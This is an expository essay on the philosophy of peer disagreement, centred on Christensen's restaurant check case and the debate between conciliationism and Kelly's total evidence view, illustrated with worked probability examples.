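# Christensen's restaurant check case and the argument for conciliating with peers

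## What happens in the restaurant case, and what does Christensen conclude from it?

In the restaurant check case, a thought experiment in epistemology (the study of knowledge and rational belief), two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out their shares of the same bill and get different answers. The philosopher David Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, used the case to ask how confident a person should remain in a belief after learning that someone equally well placed to judge disagrees. It has since become the standard example in a large literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) treats it as the central case for giving such a person's opinion as much weight as one's own, and Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, calls it canonical.

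Philosophers' views on peer disagreement fall along a spectrum. Conciliationists hold that learning that a peer disagrees usually requires moving one's confidence substantially towards the peer's. Defenders of steadfast views hold that, at least in some important cases, a person may keep the original belief. Christensen is a conciliationist, and his argument starts with the restaurant case.

### The dinner

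Five people go out to eat. They can all see the total on the bill, and they agree to add a 20% tip and split the cost evenly, regardless of what each person ate or drank. One of them and his friend each work out the shares in their heads. He becomes highly confident that each share is $43, while she becomes highly confident that it is $45. Christensen never states the total on the bill, so readers cannot check who is right.

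The rest of the case removes every ordinary reason for trusting one friend over the other. The two have long divided checks this way. They nearly always agree, and when they disagree, she is right as often as he is. Neither is especially tired or energetic tonight, neither has had noticeably more wine or coffee than the other, and neither felt more or less sure than usual about this sum.

Each diner therefore has good reason to think the other is as well informed on the question and as good at judging the evidence, which makes them epistemic peers. Their record of past disagreements is an important part of this. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who is very sure that global warming is happening rates an acquaintance as equally likely to judge the matter correctly, but would still be 95% confident of being the one who is right if the acquaintance denied it.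 The diners cannot reason this way, because their record is specifically of the occasions when they disagreed.

The first diner has two kinds of evidence. The figures for the bill, the tip and the number of people are first-order evidence, which is evidence about the question itself, and here they fully determine the answer. The friend's announcement of $45 is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well someone has judged the first-order evidence. It doesn't change the figures, but it bears on whether the first diner added up correctly.

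Christensen concludes that he should become less confident in $43 and more confident in $45. He adds, as something "perhaps less obvious", that he should now give the two answers roughly equal credence (a degree of confidence from 0 to 1). In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), he observes that even opponents of conciliationism typically accept this verdict. They dispute the reason for it and how many other disagreements it applies to.

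Some invented numbers help show why the verdict is hard to resist. Suppose each diner gets such sums right 95% of the time, and a mistake is equally likely to produce any of ten wrong answers (0.5% each). Suppose too that the diners err independently, and that all eleven candidate answers looked equally likely beforehand.

| True share | Weight of "he gets $43, she gets $45" | Probability after the disagreement |
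| --- | --- | --- |
| $43 | 0.95 × 0.005 = 0.00475 | about 49% |
| $45 | 0.005 × 0.95 = 0.00475 | about 49% |
| One of the nine other amounts | 9 × 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000225 | about 2% |

The first diner was 95% confident in his answer of $43 and should now be about 49% confident. If both diners were 99% reliable, each answer would still have a probability just under 50%. If a third diner with the same record separately gets $45, the probability of $43 drops to about half of one percent. Christensen makes the same point without the numbers, saying that if a few more peers get $45, the first diner should positively disbelieve his own answer.

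### Watches and weather forecasts

One way to resist is to count the disagreement itself against the friend. Richard Foley, in a 2001 book that Christensen discusses, argued that I normally have some reason to trust another person's opinion but lose it when our opinions conflict, because by my lights the other person has become unreliable. (Foley made an exception for people I have special reason to think equally well placed. There he recommended suspending belief.)

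Christensen grants that the friend's answer looks wrong to the first diner, and that this is some evidence that she slipped. But her disagreement is also evidence that the first diner slipped. Christensen compares this to a disagreement between two watches. Suppose my friend and I each have a one-year-old Acme watch, and both have worked fine so far. If mine reads 4:10 and hers reads 4:20, I have as much evidence that mine is slow as that hers is fast, regardless of which one I am wearing.

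A critic can reply that I read a watch from outside, whereas I have to assess a disagreement with the same mind that is party to it. Christensen answers with a second pair of peers, two meteorologists who studied together. They have the same data, know the same models, and have been equally accurate in their past forecasts. Applying the models takes judgements of similarity as well as calculation, so the case is more like a real dispute than the restaurant bill is. One forecaster arrives at a credence of 55% in rain tomorrow and the other at 45%.

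Suppose that in the morning, before either has looked at the data, they ask who is more likely to have made a mistake if he ends up at 55% and she at 45%. Each should say, from their own point of view, that the chances are equal. They then do the work and reach those figures. He now feels the force of his own reasoning but not of hers. But he knew in the morning that he would have some convincing-looking reasoning by the evening, and he still called the chances equal, so having it cannot now be a reason to think the mistake is hers. Seeing her yawn over the charts could be a reason, because it would be new information about who was likely to err.

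The argument depends mainly on this step, because it addresses the steadfast philosopher's first-person perspective, which the watch comparison seemed to overlook. But the forecaster knew only that he would have some persuasive reasoning, not what it would be. A critic can say that actually having sound reasoning is worth more than expecting to have reasoning that might be sound or unsound. Thomas Kelly's objections start from roughly this point.

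Only one share of the bill can be correct, but forecasts of 55% and 45% may both be reasonable readings of the same data, in which case neither forecaster need worry about the disagreement. Christensen calls this attitude "live and let live" and thinks it fails when an important decision depends on the answer. Suppose two doctors weigh the same evidence about a very sick patient. One has 65% credence in diagnosis A and 35% in B, because A is simpler. The other has the reverse, because B fits the data a little better. The treatment for A is excruciating. It would be strange for the first doctor to admit that his colleague's opinion is as well supported as his own, and then to order the painful treatment because A happens to be the diagnosis he reached.

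In 2007 Christensen therefore assumed Uniqueness, the thesis that a body of evidence supports exactly one fully rational attitude to a claim, but argued that much of the pressure to conciliate would survive without it. He has since decided that Uniqueness and conciliation are mostly separate issues. In an interview with Marshall in *Disagreement*, he said that a peer's dissent casts doubt on a person's reliability, whether or not it casts doubt on their rationality. An oracle might assure two forecasters who disagree about rain that both their forecasts were perfectly rational. If she has been right as often as he has when they differed, he still has reason to be less sure of his forecast. Basing the argument on reliability looks like an improvement, since the diners' track record measured accuracy.

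### The two principles

Christensen uses disagreements that are easy to dismiss to work out what the diner may and may not rely on. If a friend is confident that she is the messiah, or that her own child is the best violinist in the school, her opinion gives me little reason to revise mine, because the first belief is a recognised sign of derangement and otherwise sensible parents overrate their children. I can know both things without relying on my own view of whether this friend is the messiah or how well this child plays. The diner has no such independent reason to discount his friend's answer. He could only argue "it's $43, so she must have made the mistake", which assumes the thing in dispute.

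From these contrasts Christensen draws two principles, which he calls rough:

1. Assess the possible explanations of the disagreement in a way that is independent of your own reasoning on the disputed matter.
2. To the extent that this assessment makes your own error as good an explanation as the other person's, move your belief towards theirs.

The requirement of independent assessment became the most contested part of Christensen's position. In the 2007 paper, he tested it on a stranger version of the restaurant case, in which the friend announces a share of $450. He later reworded the requirement and called it Independence.

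Neither principle determines how far to move. To address this, Christensen returns to the doctors and supposes that the first one knows from long experience that his colleague's reasoning is slightly more reliable than his own. The first doctor should then treat the patient for B, as we would want him to if we were the patient. That only makes sense if he now has slightly more confidence in B than in A, which means he has moved past the midpoint between his credence and hers. If her small advantage takes him past the midpoint, he has little reason to stop short of it when they are equally reliable. Christensen concludes that with a full peer, one should "come close to" splitting the difference.

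### Why equal weight need not mean averaging

Splitting the difference means moving to the midpoint between two credences, not believing that the shares are $44, an answer neither diner gave. Many writers think the equal weight view, the strong form of conciliationism on which a peer's opinion counts for as much as your own, requires splitting the difference. Christensen concludes only that the diners should "come close to" doing so.

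In the invented numbers from the dinner, his credence in $43 was 95% and hers was 0.5%, so the average is 47.75%. The average for $45 is the same. That leaves 4.5% for the nine other amounts, about twice what the calculation gave them. Averaging gives them too much because it ignores that two people did the sum separately and neither got any of those nine amounts.

Averaging goes badly wrong when peers agree. Suppose both diners get $43. Averaging 95% with 95% leaves each of them at 95%, but on the same assumptions the probability that they are right rises to more than 99.9%. Christensen made the point with credences that differ slightly. Suppose I am initially very sure of some claim, but I scale back to 0.92 because I know I make mistakes. Then I learn that my peer, who presumably made the same kind of allowance, has reached 0.91. Averaging would lower my credence to 0.915, but her result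 makes it less likely that I made a mistake, so my credence should rise above 0.92. In raising it, I still give her opinion as much weight as mine. *Disagreement as Evidence*, Christensen's 2009 survey article, gives a similar example in which a doctor has a credence of 0.97 about a drug dosage, a colleague has 0.96, and an error would have practical consequences.

Averaging also has a formal defect. In *What is the "Equal Weight View"?*, Jehle and Fitelson (2009) found that it is incompatible with the standard Bayesian rule for learning from evidence. Their numbers can be applied to two forecasters who disagree about whether a front will arrive and whether it will rain. One has a credence of 0.1 in a front with rain and 0.2 in a front without rain. The other has 0.55 and 0.25. If they first learn that the front has arrived, their credences in rain become 0.33 and 0.69, which average to 0.51.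 If they average first and then learn about the front, their credence in rain is 0.59. They have the same information either way, so the order should not matter.

Christensen concludes that when two peers disagree, neither may explain the disagreement by assuming that the other is more likely to be wrong. How confident each should then be depends on how often such people make mistakes, how many different mistakes are possible, and whether the two reached their opinions independently. Christensen has never offered a general formula for this, and he says that no defender of the steadfast view has one either.

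### Scepticism and the good news

If the conclusion of the restaurant case applies more widely, it threatens the justification of many other beliefs. Peter van Inwagen had raised this problem in 1996 for beliefs about philosophy, politics and religion. He thought that any philosopher who did not want to be a sceptic had to allow that someone can be justified in accepting a thesis that equally qualified philosophers reject. To explain how he could be justified in such cases himself, he was inclined to think that he must have some insight he could not communicate. Christensen responds that van Inwagen needs a reason, independent of the disagreement, to think that he is the one with the insight. Without such a reason, he is in the same position as the forecaster at 55%.

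Christensen does not deny that conciliating leads to doubt, but his first point is that it does so more in some areas than in others. Large parts of mathematics, science and everyday belief face no significant disagreement among peers, so conciliating does not affect them. Disagreement is common where the evidence is thin or badly distributed, or where people are poor at judging it, and he counts philosophy among the fields with such conditions. Disagreement with one peer also does not always require suspending belief. If I am very confident and my peer leans only slightly the other way, the midpoint between our levels of confidence may still be high enough for me to go on believing.

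The "good news" in Christensen's subtitle is that fallible people have other fallible people to check their thinking against, much as a second person can check a drug dosage. The fact that people disagree about philosophy is old and bad news, because it shows that the conditions for doing philosophy are poor. Christensen accepts the implications of his view, including for himself. If half of his philosophical peers read the paper carefully and remained unconvinced, and he had no independent reason to think they had missed something, it would be less than fully rational for him to stay as confident in it as he was.

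One objection is that conciliating would harm research, since people defend pet theories more energetically when they are sure of them. Christensen thinks this may well be true, but replies that overconfident investigators could serve a field well and still be irrational. His reply seems right. For anyone who, like van Inwagen, wanted to keep firm convictions and be rational in holding them, it makes the doubt easier to bear but does not reduce it.

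### Can a conciliationist believe in conciliationism?

Able philosophers reject conciliationism, and Christensen estimated in 2009 that opinion was split about evenly. A conciliationist who regards these opponents as peers must therefore become less confident in conciliationism.

In *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, Christensen (2013) imagines Connie, who is 99% confident in the conciliatory view, and her peer Steadman, who is equally confident in a steadfast one. It is unclear where Connie's confidence should settle. If she conciliates, she drops to about 50%. But she then thinks the steadfast view is just as likely to be right, and on that view she should have stayed at 99%, so perhaps she should average the two results and rise to about 75%. At 75% she trusts conciliation more again, which brings her down to about 62%, and so on. The philosopher Matt Weiner showed that a stable point exists,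 at two-thirds in the simplest version, where both start out certain. Christensen finds even this peculiar, because the more Connie trusts the conciliatory view, the lower the credence she should adopt in it.

Adam Elga (2010), who was himself a leading defender of equal weight, raises a deeper form of the objection in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*. He argues that a method for forming beliefs is incoherent if it ever requires its user to switch to a rival method, because the user then has two incompatible sets of instructions for the same evidence. In Christensen's example, a philosopher starts with 0.9 credence in some theory of justification and lowers it to 0.52, as conciliationism requires, because respected colleagues reject the theory. He then conciliates about conciliationism too. Since he now trusts it less, he should give his colleagues' dissent less weight, so his credence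 in the theory should rise above 0.52, which violates the view he was following.

Elga avoids the problem by restricting the view so that people should conciliate about everything except disagreement itself. He answers the charge of special pleading by imagining that the magazine *Consumer Reports* rates consumer magazines and always ranks itself first. The editors cannot consistently present their toaster ratings as good while telling readers that a magazine with contrary ratings is better, so they have to rank themselves first. Blessenohl argues in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary* that the exemption is still arbitrary, and the objection has some force. The analogy explains why the editors cannot consistently recommend a rival, but it gives readers no reason to think the ratings are right, and conciliationists began from the idea that people should not exempt their own opinions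 from checks they apply to everyone else's.

Christensen prefers to leave the view unrestricted and deny that the objection refutes it. He considers a principle he calls Minimal Humility. Suppose I think casually about a topic for ten minutes and reach a conclusion. I then learn that many people, most of them smarter and better informed, have thought long and hard about it and have independently and unanimously decided that I am wrong. Under Minimal Humility, I should become less confident. Hardly anyone would reject this principle, yet it undermines itself in the same way when the topic is Minimal Humility itself. So a principle's capacity to undermine itself cannot show that it is false. If it could, we would also have to reject almost every view on which other people's opinions ever matter.

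This is a good reply to the charge that conciliationism is false. It is less help to someone who wants to hold the view now, because many experts actually oppose conciliationism, while the crowd of experts against Minimal Humility is hypothetical. In 2009 Christensen concluded that people attracted to conciliationism "should not be confident" that it is correct, and proposed to keep arguing for it until consensus arrived. By 2013 he thought he had underestimated the problem. Consensus would not answer Elga's argument, because the instructions would still conflict in the possible situation where experts disagreed. His later remarks to Marshall suggest that he lives with this by accepting that people who take higher-order evidence seriously will sometimes have to violate one rational ideal or another. He also admitted to being a bit more confident in conciliationism than he should be by its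 own standard.

The dispute is still going on. In *No Hope for Conciliationism*, Dixon argues that the view is almost certainly hopeless given the self-undermining challenge, and that its defenders should give it up. Justin replies that much of the problem concerns higher-order evidence in general, not peer disagreement in particular. He leaves open whether evidence about the quality of your thinking should change your beliefs about the original subject, but he thinks that if it should, conciliationism probably follows.

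## Does it matter which diner reasoned correctly?

The argument for conciliating treats the two diners alike, although at most one of them can have calculated correctly. If the share is $43, the bill supports the first diner's answer and rules out his friend's, so it seems odd that both should have to revise their views equally. Thomas Kelly's case against equal weight starts from this oddity, though he later changed his mind about how much correct reasoning counts.

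### Kelly's 2005 view

Kelly's *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005) argues that once a person has thoroughly examined the evidence, the mere fact that a peer disagrees does not make it irrational to keep their belief. On this view, if two people with the same evidence reach opposite conclusions, the one whose conclusion the evidence supports may keep it. The other should change theirs, but only because the evidence was already against it.

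Kelly holds that peers can perform unequally well on a given occasion, just as two equally skilled chess players don't always draw. Someone who stands firm therefore needs to claim only that they did better this time, not that they are cleverer than the peer or less likely to make a mistake next time.

Kelly's main argument concerns Newcomb's problem, in which you may take a closed box alone or together with an open box holding $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Kelly imagines two worlds with exactly the same arguments about what to do. In one, the people who have studied the problem are evenly split between taking one box and taking both. In the other, they all happen to find the case for one box more convincing, for no deeper reason. He thinks a student who has worked through the arguments should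 reach the same view in both worlds. In the unanimous world she can still see that people might have favoured two boxes, and how much this should trouble her depends on how good their arguments would be. Those arguments would be no weaker if everyone agreed only because a tyrant had killed the people who favoured two boxes.

Kelly also worried that if I already have all the evidence behind my friend's belief, treating her belief as further evidence may count the same thing twice. Similarly, an insurer charges teenagers more because they tend to drive recklessly, but if it knew exactly how recklessly one teenager drove, her age would add no useful information. Kelly did not think this settled the matter, and the comparison seems to fail in an important respect. The insurer in the example knows how the teenager drives, but a diner can see every figure on the bill and still get the sum wrong.

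### Seventeen expert calculators

Christensen replied by applying Kelly's reasoning to the dinner. The first diner might say that $43 may well be correct, that if so he has nothing to revise, and that the only question is what the figures support. He could say the same if he were dining with 17 expert mental calculators who all got $45. Yet it would then be grossly irrational for him to stay as confident as before, even if $43 were the right answer.

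A second example involves no disagreement. A doctor has just worked out a dosage when she learns that she was earlier given a drug that causes 99% of people to make mistakes in such tasks. Even if her answer is correct, she must have it checked before the patient gets the dose, because she can't tell whether she is among the other 1%.

Christensen thinks the student should be less confident in taking one box in the world where opinion is divided than in the other world. She already knew that a peer could disagree with her, but she learns something new when she finds one who does, because this makes it more likely that she has actually made a mistake. She can't learn this by imagining a rational opponent, because if she has misjudged the arguments, she will very likely misjudge how such an opponent would assess them.

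The two diners are still not equally rational. If he was right, she was wrong and neither changes their answer, then both have ignored evidence that they might be wrong, but she has also made a mistake in the sum. Christensen admits that it is odd for rationality to require someone to abandon the answer that the original evidence best supports. Someone who knew they were perfectly rational would have no reason to defer to anyone, but the diner has good evidence that he is not perfectly rational.

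### The total evidence view

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, an abridged version of a 2010 essay, Kelly (2011) gave up the idea that a correct reasoner may ignore a peer. He describes a mathematician who proves a long-open conjecture. Her proof is sound, and she is practically certain that it is. She then shows it to one respected colleague after another, making sure they don't influence each other, and all of them say it is unsound.

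Kelly thinks someone who reasoned correctly should still become less confident as one colleague after another disagrees with her, even though they are all wrong. He adds that even the first colleague's verdict must count for something. If it could count for nothing, she could be just as confident after hearing it, and the same would be true of each later verdict. People who reason well usually have some sense that they have done so, but they can't be sure of it, and giving a peer's view no weight amounts to being certain that the peer made the mistake.

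Kelly still denies that dissent wipes out the original evidence. Suppose two peers study the same substantial body of evidence about a hypothesis. One arrives at a credence of 0.2, which the evidence supports, and the other badly overestimates the support and arrives at 0.8. If they split the difference, both end up at 0.5. Kelly finds it plausible that both should move, but not that they should move equally far. After comparing notes, they have the original evidence plus two facts about how each of them responded to it. Splitting the difference uses only those two facts, so the answer would have been 0.5 whatever the original evidence had supported. Kelly asks why beliefs should get this special treatment, since he thinks another person's belief is evidence for the same reason a strip of litmus paper is, because it is a reliable sign of how things are.

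On Kelly's total evidence view, the right credence depends on the first-order and higher-order evidence together. The two peers' opinions are about equally strong and point in opposite directions, so adding them makes the whole body of evidence less one-sided. The reasonable credence for both peers is therefore above 0.2 but below 0.5. If it were 0.35, the peer who was right would move by 0.15 and the other by 0.45. Kelly has no general rule for finding the figure, since he thinks the balance between the two kinds of evidence varies from case to case. With enough separately formed opinions, the first-order evidence hardly matters, and his view then leads to almost the same credence as equal weight.

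In Kelly's second numerical case, both peers are wrong. The evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but one peer arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9, and they settle on 0.8. On the equal weight view, as Kelly understands it, learning each other's opinion makes 0.8 the reasonable credence for them, even though both misread the evidence, and they would be unreasonable to be any less confident. Giving up averaging would not remove the problem, because two people who both lean towards a hypothesis may then have reason to go even higher than 0.8. Kelly thinks the same logic applies to a person on her own. If peers' opinions determine what is reasonable, and hers is the only opinion so far, then whatever credence she forms becomes reasonable once she notices that she has it.

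The total evidence view can still require two people to suspend judgment. Suppose two spectators with equally good eyesight stand side by side at the finish of a very close horse race. It looks to one as if Horse A won and to the other as if Horse B did. Each began with different evidence, since the finish looked different to them, and when they pool that evidence, the total favours neither horse. Kelly can therefore agree that both should give up their original beliefs, even though many people take such cases as support for equal weight.

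The restaurant case is harder for Kelly to explain this way, because both diners read the same figures. Those figures entail $43, much as a proof entails its theorem, so one friend's disagreement should apparently do little to outweigh them. Yet even most opponents of conciliationism agree that the diners should give the two answers roughly equal credence. Kelly could reply that the mathematician recognises her proof as a proof, while a diner who does a quick sum has no comparable grasp of his answer. That reply is plausible, but it explains the verdict by the reliability of the diner's method, as a conciliationist would.

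### What conciliating leaves uncorrected

Christensen replied in 2011 that conciliationism describes the right response to only one piece of evidence, the other person's opinion, so it doesn't make the belief of the peers at 0.8 rational. Someone who responds correctly to that opinion after mishandling the rest of the evidence will usually still have a bad belief.

Kelly had anticipated a defence like this and thought it led to a puzzle. The peers who began with credences of 0.2 and 0.8 both moved to 0.5. If only the first is now reasonable, then two people with the same credence and the same evidence can differ in whether they are reasonable.

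Christensen answers that the same fact can bear differently on different people. Suppose he takes a pill in a drug trial, with a 50% chance that it contains a drug that ruins people's algebra without their noticing. He should be much less confident than usual in his answer to an algebra problem. A bystander who works on the same problem, and knows all about his pill, has no reason to doubt her own answer. Disagreement works partly in the same way, because a peer's dissent is evidence that the person it contradicts has misread the evidence. That person can't use their own opinion as a check that they read it correctly. Reflecting that I got $43 gives me no new reason to be confident in that answer, but learning that my friend also got $43 would.

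The peer who correctly arrived at 0.2 has only one outside check on her reasoning, the other peer's opinion, which supports 0.8. On the equal weight view, she should move to 0.5. For the peer at 0.8, the original evidence and the other peer's opinion both support 0.2, so he hasn't moved far enough if he stops at 0.5. A bystander sees one opinion on each side and should end up below 0.5, as Kelly says. Kelly's argument from balanced opinions is therefore right for bystanders, but Christensen denies that it applies to the peers.

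| View | Peer who correctly began at 0.2 | Peer who wrongly began at 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kelly in 2005 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Splitting the difference | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total evidence view | Between 0.2 and 0.5 | Between 0.2 and 0.5 |
| Christensen in 2011, defending equal weight | 0.5 | 0.2, if he corrects his first mistake |

Christensen's position answers the charge that conciliation discards the original evidence, but it has a drawback. The person who reasoned well should end up further from what that evidence supports than the person who reasoned badly, provided the second person now corrects every mistake. Christensen can reply that only the person who reasoned well has received misleading evidence, and that following misleading evidence is not irrational. Still, neither peer knows which column of the table applies to them.

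In *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, Cohen argues against Kelly from the premise that how far a person should revise a belief depends only on what their evidence supports. Kelly says the correct peer should move less than halfway when the other peer has reasoned badly. Cohen thinks Kelly should agree that the two ought to meet in the middle if both had responded reasonably to the evidence. How far the correct peer should move would then depend on whether the other had reasoned badly, but Cohen holds that the correct peer's evidence gives her no information about that. He concludes that she should split the difference in either case. He is more tentative about what the mistaken peer should do, hence the "almost" in his title.

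Kelly would reject the claim that she has no such information. He thinks a person can sometimes see directly that the evidence supports a conclusion, without needing separate evidence of having judged it well. Cohen replies that evidence for a hypothesis is not itself evidence about what one can reasonably believe on the basis of it. Much of the dispute is about this point. Kelly's claim is believable for a short proof that someone has checked line by line, but much less so for a sum done once in the head, where a wrong answer can feel as obvious as a right one.

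### Could disagreements alone show that you are the better judge?

In 2007 Elga argued against every alternative to equal weight. Suppose that whenever you and a peer disagree about whether a claim is true, you may be 70% confident that the peer is wrong. After 100 disagreements you should expect to have been right about 70 times. If the cases are unrelated, you should be more than 99.9% confident that you were right more often than your peer. Without checking any answers, you would have concluded that you are the better judge, and your peer could use the same disagreements to conclude the opposite. Elga thinks this is absurd whichever of you has actually judged better.

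Kelly agrees that the argument defeats any view on which people may always give their own opinions extra weight. He denies that it applies to the total evidence view, which does not always permit you to be 70% confident, since the total evidence will favour your answer in some disagreements and your peer's in others. If you really have read the evidence better in most of a long series of cases, Kelly sees nothing absurd in your becoming confident on that basis that you are the better judge.

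Kelly adds that Elga's argument would make it too hard to learn that someone is not a peer. Suppose a stranger in a seminar seems sensible at the first meeting, but over the term defends one view after another with what look like flimsy arguments. You might reasonably stop regarding him as a peer, based only on the disputed questions. For Kelly, whether you are being reasonable depends on whether the stranger's arguments really are flimsy or you are too dogmatic to see their merits. He concedes that the two situations can feel the same to you.

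Christensen shows that a conciliationist can also come to trust the stranger less. He imagines that 99% of almanacs are 98% accurate, while the other 1% come from a careless publisher and are only 1% accurate. I am sure that mine is one of the good ones. If a stranger's almanac contradicts mine on a single true-or-false claim, my confidence in my almanac's answer should fall from 98% to about 60%, assuming the two books err independently. If it contradicts mine on 17 unrelated claims, the stranger almost certainly has a bad almanac, because two good ones would hardly ever differ so often. My confidence in each of my almanac's answers should then rise to well above 99%.

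I can reach this conclusion without assuming that any of my almanac's 17 answers is correct, but I do need a prior reason to trust my almanac more than an arbitrary one. In the seminar, my reason would be that I am surer of my own basic competence than of a stranger's. This greatly weakens Kelly's example, because conciliating over one disagreement does not commit anyone to conciliating over an endless run of them. The same reasoning would not help the diners, who have been right equally often in their past disagreements.

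### Does equal weight depend on Uniqueness?

The numerical cases assume Uniqueness, the thesis that only one credence is fully rational on the evidence. Kelly thinks the thesis is false and grants it only for the sake of argument, but he also thinks that defenders of equal weight need it. Suppose my credence in a hypothesis is 0.7, yours is slightly lower, and we have both recognised all along that the evidence makes both credences reasonable. Equal weight would require each of us to change our credence when we meet, but Kelly sees no reason why we should. He thinks the most promising reply for its defenders is to deny that such a case is possible, which means accepting Uniqueness. In Bayesian terms, even the slightest departure from a single set of starting probabilities would then be irrational. Kelly says that most Bayesians, including strict ones, would find this too extreme.

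Christensen supported Uniqueness with the case of the two doctors who weigh simplicity and fit with the data differently. The first doctor can ask whether his colleague's way of weighing them generally leads to beliefs as accurate as his own. If it does, he has no reason to think he is closer to the truth about this patient, and if it doesn't, he should not call her way equally rational.

Even if several weightings are rational, some disagreements call for a change of view. The doctors' opinions may be too far apart for both to be rational. Or they could both be rational only if they sat at opposite ends of the permitted range, which is some evidence that at least one lies outside it. This explains why large disagreements matter without assuming Uniqueness, but it doesn't explain why Kelly's two people, whose credences are close together and known to be reasonable, should revise them at all.

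Cohen agrees with Kelly that Uniqueness is probably false, but rejects Kelly's claim that equal weight requires it. Cohen thinks equal weight needs only the weaker claim that although two credences may both be rational on the same evidence, a person who knows this cannot rationally keep either. If my credence is 0.7 and my peer's is 0.6, one of us will turn out to be closer to the truth, and I have no reason to think it is me. Concern for accuracy therefore gives me a reason to move even if my credence was perfectly rational. But the weaker claim is also demanding, because taken literally it implies that a person who learns that every credence from 0.6 to 0.7 is reasonable can no longer reasonably hold any of them.

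### Two questions about the same diner

Philosophers are still debating whether conciliation neglects the evidence. Bradley (2025), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism*, discusses the restaurant case and suggests that the two sides are often using "ought" in different senses. Suppose Bernard wants some gin and has good reason to believe that his glass contains it, but the glass actually contains petrol. In one sense he ought not to drink it, because it is petrol, but in another sense he ought to, given his evidence.

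Bradley thinks the same holds for the diner who correctly got $43. If the only standard is responding correctly to the bill, he ought to believe $43, as Kelly's 2005 view implies. If he is deciding what to do next, given his answer and how reliable he expects to be, he ought to lower his confidence in $43 to about 50%. In this second sense, his friend ought to revise her confidence by the same amount, but that doesn't make her rational overall, because the advice takes her first answer as given, whether or not it was justified. The bill still matters for him, since it was his reason for answering $43.

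Bradley finds a third sense, which concerns what the diner should believe given all his evidence, including the evidence that he may have made a mistake. In this sense, he should start from the answer the bill really supports and then allow for his own unreliability. But a diner who could tell which answer that is could simply believe it. Bradley concedes that this principle may not fit neatly as either a standard for judging people or a rule they can follow.

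If Bradley is right, the two camps disagree less than they seem to, though they can still dispute which sense of "ought" has real authority. A conciliationist can accept most of this, because a diner who has to put money on the table is deciding what to do next. Kelly probably can't, since he means the total evidence view to cover what the diner should believe at that moment, not just how someone who already knew the right answer would grade the diner.

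## When may a diner dismiss the friend's answer?

Christensen also describes a dinner at which the friend becomes confident that each person owes $450. Five shares of $43 come to $215, so a single share of $450 would be more than twice the whole tab. Christensen holds that the first diner should not take this answer as seriously as his own, and nearly everyone agrees that he may dismiss it. But the friend has the same track record as before, so a defender of equal weight has to explain what has changed.

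The fact that $450 is more than the whole bill may not be enough for the diner to dismiss his friend's answer, because that fact is also his reason for believing that the share isn't $450. If he can use it against her here, it is hard to see why he couldn't say in the ordinary case that she must be wrong because the share is $43.

Christensen looks at how the two diners reached their beliefs. The first diner did the sum in his head and also made a common-sense check that schoolchildren learn, comparing one share with the total. People get this comparison wrong far less often than they get sums wrong, and the friend very probably hasn't made it, so the best explanation of the disagreement is that she made a mistake. If the first diner had got $450 himself, the same check would have led him to reject it, so he isn't favouring his reasoning just because it is his.

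Christensen allows that the diner might shift his view slightly, since someone could have ordered a very expensive bottle of wine without his noticing, and he could also have misread the total. Christensen also warns that people may not state their real reasons. If a child who is just learning arithmetic gets $45, I might say "It's $43, so she's wrong", but my real reason for keeping my answer is that I am better at arithmetic than she is.

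### Being very sure is not enough

A simpler explanation would be that the diner is extremely sure the share isn't $450, and that anyone that sure may dismiss a peer. Christensen gives two cases against this explanation.

In the first case, a friend holds one of a million lottery tickets. Each ticket has three six-digit numbers, and their sum is the number entered in the draw. I add up her numbers in my head and find that the total doesn't match the winning number in the newspaper. I am at least 99.9999% confident that she has lost. Then she does the sum herself and says she has won. If I can rule out that she is joking, my confidence should fall a lot.

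Suppose each of us adds such numbers correctly 95% of the time, and a mistake is equally likely to produce any of a million totals. In 100 million draws, she would win and add correctly while I made a mistake about 4.75 times (one in a million × 95% × 5%). She would lose but reach the winning number by mistake about 5 times (5% × one in a million). So I should think it nearly as likely as not that she has won. I was confident mainly because so few tickets win, but she knows that too. We disagree only about the sum, and I am no more reliable than she is at adding.

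If Christensen is right about his second case, a diner needs more than an obvious-looking answer to dismiss the friend's. In that case, two friends with the kind of calculating ability associated with savant syndrome can each tell at a glance whether an eight-digit number is prime. They are equally accurate and very rarely wrong. One "sees" that a number is prime, while the other "sees" that it isn't. Christensen thinks each should become less confident, even though their own answer still looks obvious to them. Neither has any reason to think their own method is more reliable, whereas the diner who hears $450 does.

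### Elga's and Kelly's explanations

Elga reaches the same verdict on the $450 case from a different starting point. On his account, you treat someone as a peer if you think, before a disagreement arises, that the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken in it. That judgment can vary with the kind of disagreement. On the way to the restaurant, the first diner would have said that he and his friend were equally likely to be wrong if their answers differed by $2, but not if his answer looked sensible and hers came to more than the whole bill. The equal weight view requires only that he judge the disagreement as he would have beforehand.

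This fits both dinners, but a lot depends on how the diner is allowed to describe the disagreement in advance. Anyone can check whether a share is larger than the total. "My friend's answer strikes me as absurd" is a much easier test to meet, and people with strong political views often feel this way about the other side's conclusions. Someone who relies on that feeling needs to know how often it has been right when a peer disagreed, and few people have that record outside arithmetic.

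Kelly considers the $450 case at least an apparent problem for the equal weight view, because a person can give a patently absurd answer however strong your evidence that they are a peer. On his total evidence view, the diner can dismiss the answer because he knows the total of the bill, and that total makes it completely unreasonable to take $450 seriously, whoever believes it. This first-order evidence far outweighs the friend's opinion. But Christensen's requirement of independent assessment forbids the diner from using the bill itself as a reason to dismiss his friend's answer. Kelly later criticized that requirement in *Disagreement and the Burdens of Judgment* (2013).

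Kelly's explanation is the simplest of the three. But if the share is $43, the bill rules out $45 as conclusively as $450, so he again has to appeal to the reliability of the diner's method to explain why the two dinners differ.

### Lackey's justificationist view

In *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, Jennifer Lackey (2008) offers a fourth explanation, which also covers answers that aren't absurd. She divides the field into conformists, who think you cannot rationally keep a belief when a peer believes the opposite, and nonconformists, who think you can. She objects that both sides treat disagreement as something that either has force by itself or doesn't. On her justificationist view, a disagreement's force depends on how much justified confidence you had in the belief and on what you know about your own condition.

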